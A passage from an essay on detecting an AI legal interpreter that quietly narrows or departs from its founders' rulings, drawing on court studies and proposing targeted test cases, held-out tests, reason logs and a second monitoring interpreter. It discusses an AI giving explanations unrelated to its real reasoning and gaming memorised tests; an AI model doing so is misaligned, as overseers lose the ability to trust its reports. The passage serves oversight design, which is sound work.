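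They do provide indirect evidence that some of the distinctions are really disagreements with the precedent. They estimated the political distance between the Court that set each precedent and the Court that later cited it. On one of their best-performing measures, the predicted chance that a citation was negative rose from 47 per cent when the two Courts were closest to 66 per cent when they were furthest apart. If distinctions depended only on the facts of the cases, politics should matter much less. But the method cannot identify which distinctions are suspicious, and it leaves out precedents that the Court stopped mentioning. About half of the Court's decisions since 1953 never received a positive or negative label.

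A community could keep the same statistics on its interpreter, and a sudden rise in distinctions from one ruling would be worth investigating. The total number of distinctions would mean little, since the Supreme Court distinguishes its precedents nearly as often as it follows them.

### What dissenting judges reported in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has openly overruled its own decisions to widen people's rights but never to favour a government, so a count of overrulings would miss any departure in a government's favour. Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, looked instead at complaints by the Court's own judges. Two research assistants read the separate opinions in almost 400 judgments from 1999 to 2018 by the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases. They recorded whether each opinion accused the majority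 of departing from earlier case law, and in whose favour. Helfer and Voeten call an opinion a "walking back dissent" if it accused the majority of departing from case law in the government's favour, even if its author agreed with the result.

Such opinions accompanied 24 per cent of judgments between 1999 and 2005, and 40 per cent between 2012 and 2018. *¿El retroceso de los derechos humanos en Europa?* (2021), a Spanish translation of Helfer and Voeten's full study, reports that 249 of 791 separate opinions accused the majority of departing from precedent in one direction or the other. Only eight of these said that the majority had done so openly, while 46 said that it had overruled tacitly and 195 that it had misread, ignored or failed to apply earlier cases.

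Some of the accusations came in cases that the applicant had won, where the outcome alone would not have revealed the alleged departure. Between 2012 and 2018, 36 per cent of the judgments that found a violation carried a walking back dissent, twice the earlier rate. In *Beuze v Belgium* (2018), the Grand Chamber held that Belgium had violated a suspect's right to a fair trial. Four judges agreed with that result but accused the majority of overruling the principle that suspects should as a rule have access to a lawyer from their first police interview, which the Court had repeated in more than a hundred judgments.

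In *Dissenting Opinions and Rights Protection in the European Court*, Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas (2021) dispute the figures. They re-examined two sets of judgments that should have fitted the theory best, and found a walking back dissent in fewer than one in four and only one judgment that had plausibly reduced protection. They also said the original results were impossible to reproduce. Helfer and Voeten (2021) replied in *Walking Back Dissents on the European Court of Human Rights* that their critics had coded a very small subset by stricter and vaguer criteria.

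The dispute is probably about the loosest category, claims that the majority had misread or ignored past cases. The two assistants agreed only 77 per cent of the time on whether an opinion accused the majority of departing from past cases, and nearly all their disagreements concerned these claims. The rise remains when they are left out. Opinions alleging an open or tacit overruling in a government's favour went from two in the first period to eight in the second and fifteen in the third. The numbers are small, however, and judges were also writing more separate opinions of every kind. From 2012, recent law graduates from Yale and elsewhere were helping some judges write them.

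Dissenting judges may also be wrong when they accuse a majority of departing from precedent. In *Moreira Ferreira v Portugal (No 2)* (2017), one group of dissenters accused the majority of surrendering the Court's authority to national judges, while another accused it of stealthily overruling settled case law in the opposite direction. A dissent is a good reason to examine a judgment closely, but readers still have to decide who is right. If every judge has moved away from precedent in the same way, there will be no dissent.

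### Forty-eight cases that can expose an interpreter

Scholars who study courts are limited to the disputes that people bring, but the designers of an AI interpreter can invent disputes, give it the same one many times and change one fact at a time. The permit example shows which disputes are worth inventing.

Ada Brandt won because her gathering was free. It was also small and short, but it was noisy and held at a busy hour. If the designers only repeat her case, they test one of the 1,024 possible cases, and an interpreter that has confined the decision to its facts will pass.

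They might then try versions of her case that favour her more, in which the choir is quieter, sings at a less busy hour or cleans up afterwards. Counting the original, there are 16 cases in which the resident's position is at least as strong as Brandt's. An interpreter that had confined the decision to its facts might get some of them wrong. But any interpreter that respects the result and its obvious implications must get all 16 right, whether or not it accepts the reason.

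The judges' reason settles 64 cases, which leaves 48 others. In each of these, the gathering is free and the council can point to nothing except noise and a busy hour, but the gathering is large, or long, or both. An interpreter that follows the result and has dropped the reason can give itself away only here:

| The free gathering is | Cases | If Brandt won because it was free | If "small" is read in | If "short" is read in | If both are read in |
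|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and short | 16 | Resident wins | Resident wins | Resident wins | Resident wins |
| Small and long | 16 | Resident wins | Resident wins | Open | Open |
| Large and short | 16 | Resident wins | Open | Resident wins | Open |
| Large and long | 16 | Resident wins | Open | Open | Open |

The large, long gatherings are the best tests because all three narrower readings leave them open. In the hardest of the 16, the only fact in the resident's favour is that there is no charge, while noise and a busy hour both favour the council. Suppose forty people hold a free poetry contest with a great deal of shouting through a busy Sunday afternoon, without telling any of the neighbours, and leave their litter behind. Every other case among the 64 is at least as strong for the resident. An interpreter must decide all 64 correctly if it rules for the poets and never switches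 to the council's side because a resident's case has become stronger.

The designers could also make the poets' victory a reference ruling. Its result alone would then bind the interpreter as tightly as Brandt's reason did, because the interpreter would have no other helpful facts to read into it.

The same method works for any reference ruling. The designers keep the fact the decision rested on, remove everything else that helped the winner, and leave in everything that helped the loser. On the island, the two uses that the founders forbade during a shortage were also frivolous, which made the decisions easier. If the designers keep the shortage but replace the frivolous use with a useful one, they can construct the case of Elif's melons before a drought occurs.

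Tests chosen at random would do much worse. Only 48 of the 1,024 cases can expose a result-only interpreter, so a random set of twenty would contain none of them about 38 per cent of the time.

A correct answer is still weaker evidence than a wrong one, because an interpreter that has dropped the reason may let the poets off anyway, for example because it likes poetry. The designers should therefore try many of the 48 cases, vary details that ought not to matter, and put each case to the interpreter more than once.

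Test cases should also describe the world as it now is. If the interpreter has begun to count the town's growth against residents, a test case set in the small town of Brandt's day will not reveal it.

The founders may find that they do not want to let the poets off. In that case their recorded reason was broader than they meant, and they have learned this before giving the interpreter any power. They should write down their own answers before reading the interpreter's, because a fluent explanation might persuade them to agree.

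### Recording reasons and the facts that count

Besides tests that can detect a departure, there are safeguards that make one harder to carry out. The most direct safeguard is to bind the interpreter to the reasons for the reference rulings as well as their results. Each ruling would come with a short record of who won, which facts were decisive, and which opposing facts the founders considered and found too weak. An interpreter that fined the poets would then contradict the record, and anyone could point to the line it contradicted.

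The founders can record a reason only if they agree on one, and for some rulings they may agree only on the result, as the justices who decided *Apodaca* did. People can still argue about how general a written reason is, as they did with *Rylands*. The founders can reduce this argument with little effort by adding a few invented cases on each side of the line. For example, they could note that their reason covers a free rally of three hundred but not a free party behind ropes.

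An interpreter that accepts every recorded reason can still depart from precedent by finding new facts that outweigh those reasons. The founders could prevent this by fixing the list of facts that count. But then the interpreter could not consider loudspeakers, for example, if nobody owned one when the founders wrote the list.

Keeping a log of new facts is less rigid. For every new kind of fact, the interpreter would record which side it favours, which case first relied on it, and whether it was already present in each reference ruling. The last entry would show when an interpreter had treated an old fact, such as the houses beside the common, as new. The log might also show that new facts keep favouring one side. If they were equally likely to help either side, ten in a row would favour the council only about once in a thousand times. But an honest interpreter could produce the same run,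 because a growing town puts steadily more pressure on its common, so the pattern would justify an inquiry without proving a departure.

Somebody has to read the log, which takes a lot of work if the interpreter decides thousands of disputes a day. The community could require human approval before a new kind of fact changes any result. This would delay only a few cases, because new kinds of fact should be much rarer than new cases.

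### Making the interpreter defend its distinctions

Whenever the interpreter declines to apply a reference ruling that looks relevant, it could be required to name the ruling, identify the difference between the cases, and explain either why that difference weakens the recorded reason or what separate consideration outweighs it. Readers could then apply the tests of Raz and Lamond. For example, an interpreter that let Elif drain the well would have to explain why it matters to her thirsty neighbours that she sells the melons.

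The interpreter's explanation may have little to do with how it reached the decision, as with DeepSeek's account of the refund. The designers can check by resubmitting the dispute with one fact changed. If the explanation is that Elif won because melons are her living, they can make her a hobby gardener and leave everything else the same. If she still wins, her livelihood did not decide the case. This test is easy to run on software but impossible with a judge, who would remember the earlier version.

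This check is better at showing that a stated reason isn't the interpreter's real one than at showing that it is a bad one. If the hobby gardener loses, the designers learn only that the interpreter cares about livelihoods, and they still have to judge whether the founders did. A capable system could also write a respectable defence of nearly any distinction. Llewellyn noticed that escaping a precedent takes skill, and a community will presumably choose the most skilful interpreter it can get.

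### Unpublished cases and a second interpreter

A good score proves little if the designers trained the interpreter on the tests, as Anthropic's experiments with misconduct suggested. The designers can catch an interpreter that has memorised the right answers by testing it on cases kept out of both training and publication. Each case loses value once the interpreter or the people training it have seen it, so the designers must keep writing new ones.

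Secrecy may also be unfair, because nobody should have to obey a ruling she cannot read. The 48 cases avoid this problem because anyone who knows Brandt's case and the reason for it can work out that the poets should win. The designers therefore keep only their choice of questions secret, and they can publish each case when they retire it.

All these safeguards depend on people thinking of the right question in advance. A second interpreter could look for departures in real disputes. It would receive the same charter, rulings and reasons as the first, review each decision, and write a dissent whenever it thought the first had abandoned a recorded reason. In Strasbourg, judges who did this pointed out changes like the one in *Beuze*, which would not have shown up in a record of wins and losses.

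The second system must not be a copy of the first. The community could buy it from another developer, or train one system mainly on the results and the other mainly on the reasons. Two systems that learned law from the same books may still share a misreading.

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the first interpreter decides 1,000 disputes and departs from the charter in ten. The second objects to nine of these, but also to 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. Only nine of its 59 dissents are right. People would have to read 59 decisions instead of 1,000, which is worthwhile if they still read carefully after dozens of false alarms. The designers must also decide how readily the second interpreter should object, and the Strasbourg dispute suggests that the number of dissents will depend heavily on that choice.

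### A lawful way to overrule

An interpreter that is not allowed to overrule a ruling it considers wrong may narrow the ruling instead, as the House of Lords and the amoraim did. A community could give its interpreter the better option of applying the ruling, stating publicly that it thinks the ruling is wrong, and referring the question to people who have the power to overrule it.

This safeguard removes the best excuse for narrowing, though it does not detect departures by itself. Once there is a lawful way to correct a ruling, an interpreter cannot defend a strained reading as the only way to avoid injustice.

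The power to overrule may not be enough to stop an interpreter from quietly narrowing precedents, since the US Supreme Court narrows precedents that it could overrule. The justices may do this partly because narrowing is easier, as they owe a special justification only when they overrule. A community could remove this advantage by requiring its interpreter to justify a narrowing as fully as a proposal to overrule, much as Rice and Boeglin propose for cases confined to their facts.

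The drawback is that whoever controls the power to overrule can discard the founders' principles altogether. They would at least have to do so publicly, so anyone who objected would know what had changed.

### When the founders were wrong

The main objection to binding an interpreter to reasons is that the founders' reasons may be bad. The 48 cases that can expose a narrowing interpreter are also the ones where narrowing could have corrected a mistake. If the judges were wrong to think that the absence of a charge outweighs noise at a busy hour, an interpreter bound only by Brandt's result has to repeat the error in 16 of the possible cases, while one bound by the reason has to repeat it in 64.

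Klein (2008) argues in *Modesty, of a Sort, in the Setting of Precedents* that when a court decides no more than it must, it leaves later judges more discretion, which makes them more likely to correct earlier mistakes. Drawing on other legal scholars, he adds that the first dispute to reach a court is often untypical and that the judges may not realise it. Brandt's judges were deciding a case about twelve singers, but the reason they chose also covers forty people shouting poetry all afternoon. In real cases, narrowing has sometimes done good in this way, as it did for the injured children in the House of Lords and for phone owners in some American lower courts.

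Part of the answer is that a recorded reason need not bind as a rule without exceptions. Under the reason model, most free gatherings remain open to an exception. Suppose the islanders discover that heavy pumping in winter, when nobody is short of water, draws seawater into the well and spoils it for the following year. The founders never thought about salt, so an interpreter bound by their reason could treat it as a new consideration, enter it in the log and forbid the pumping. The interpreter can correct mistakes the founders made through ignorance in this way, but not cases in which they considered the competing facts and ranked them badly.

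For mistakes of that kind, the objector has to trust the interpreter to know which rulings deserve softening. An interpreter that can soften bad rulings can also weaken good ones, and it will regard both as corrections. The economic model that showed biased judges improving the law relied partly on differences between the judges, which a single system deciding every case lacks. Klein also mentions the opposite argument, that strongly binding precedents leave less room for later judges' personal values.

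If people keep the power to overrule, they can correct the founders' bad rankings without giving the interpreter that freedom. This works only if they listen to complaints, and there is some evidence that the US Supreme Court does. Epstein and colleagues looked at how other courts had treated each precedent in the year before the justices reconsidered it. Their model estimated a 22 per cent chance that the justices would depart from a precedent when none of those treatments was negative, and a 90 per cent chance when almost nine in ten were negative. The justices may have been responding to the criticism, or they and the lower courts may have noticed the same faults independently.

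The objection still largely holds where the people who could overrule a ruling benefit from it. Black Americans in the segregated states could hardly have relied on their legislatures to correct *Plessy*. If most of the island's households have deep storage tanks and never run short, they may see no reason to correct a founding error that hurts the few households without such tanks.

Such a community might generally bind its interpreter to reasons but let it soften rulings that burden people who lack the votes to change them. For those rulings, the 48 cases would no longer distinguish a faithful interpreter from a drifting one, since both might refuse to follow the old reason. The islanders would instead have to read the log, the written defences and the second interpreter's dissents.
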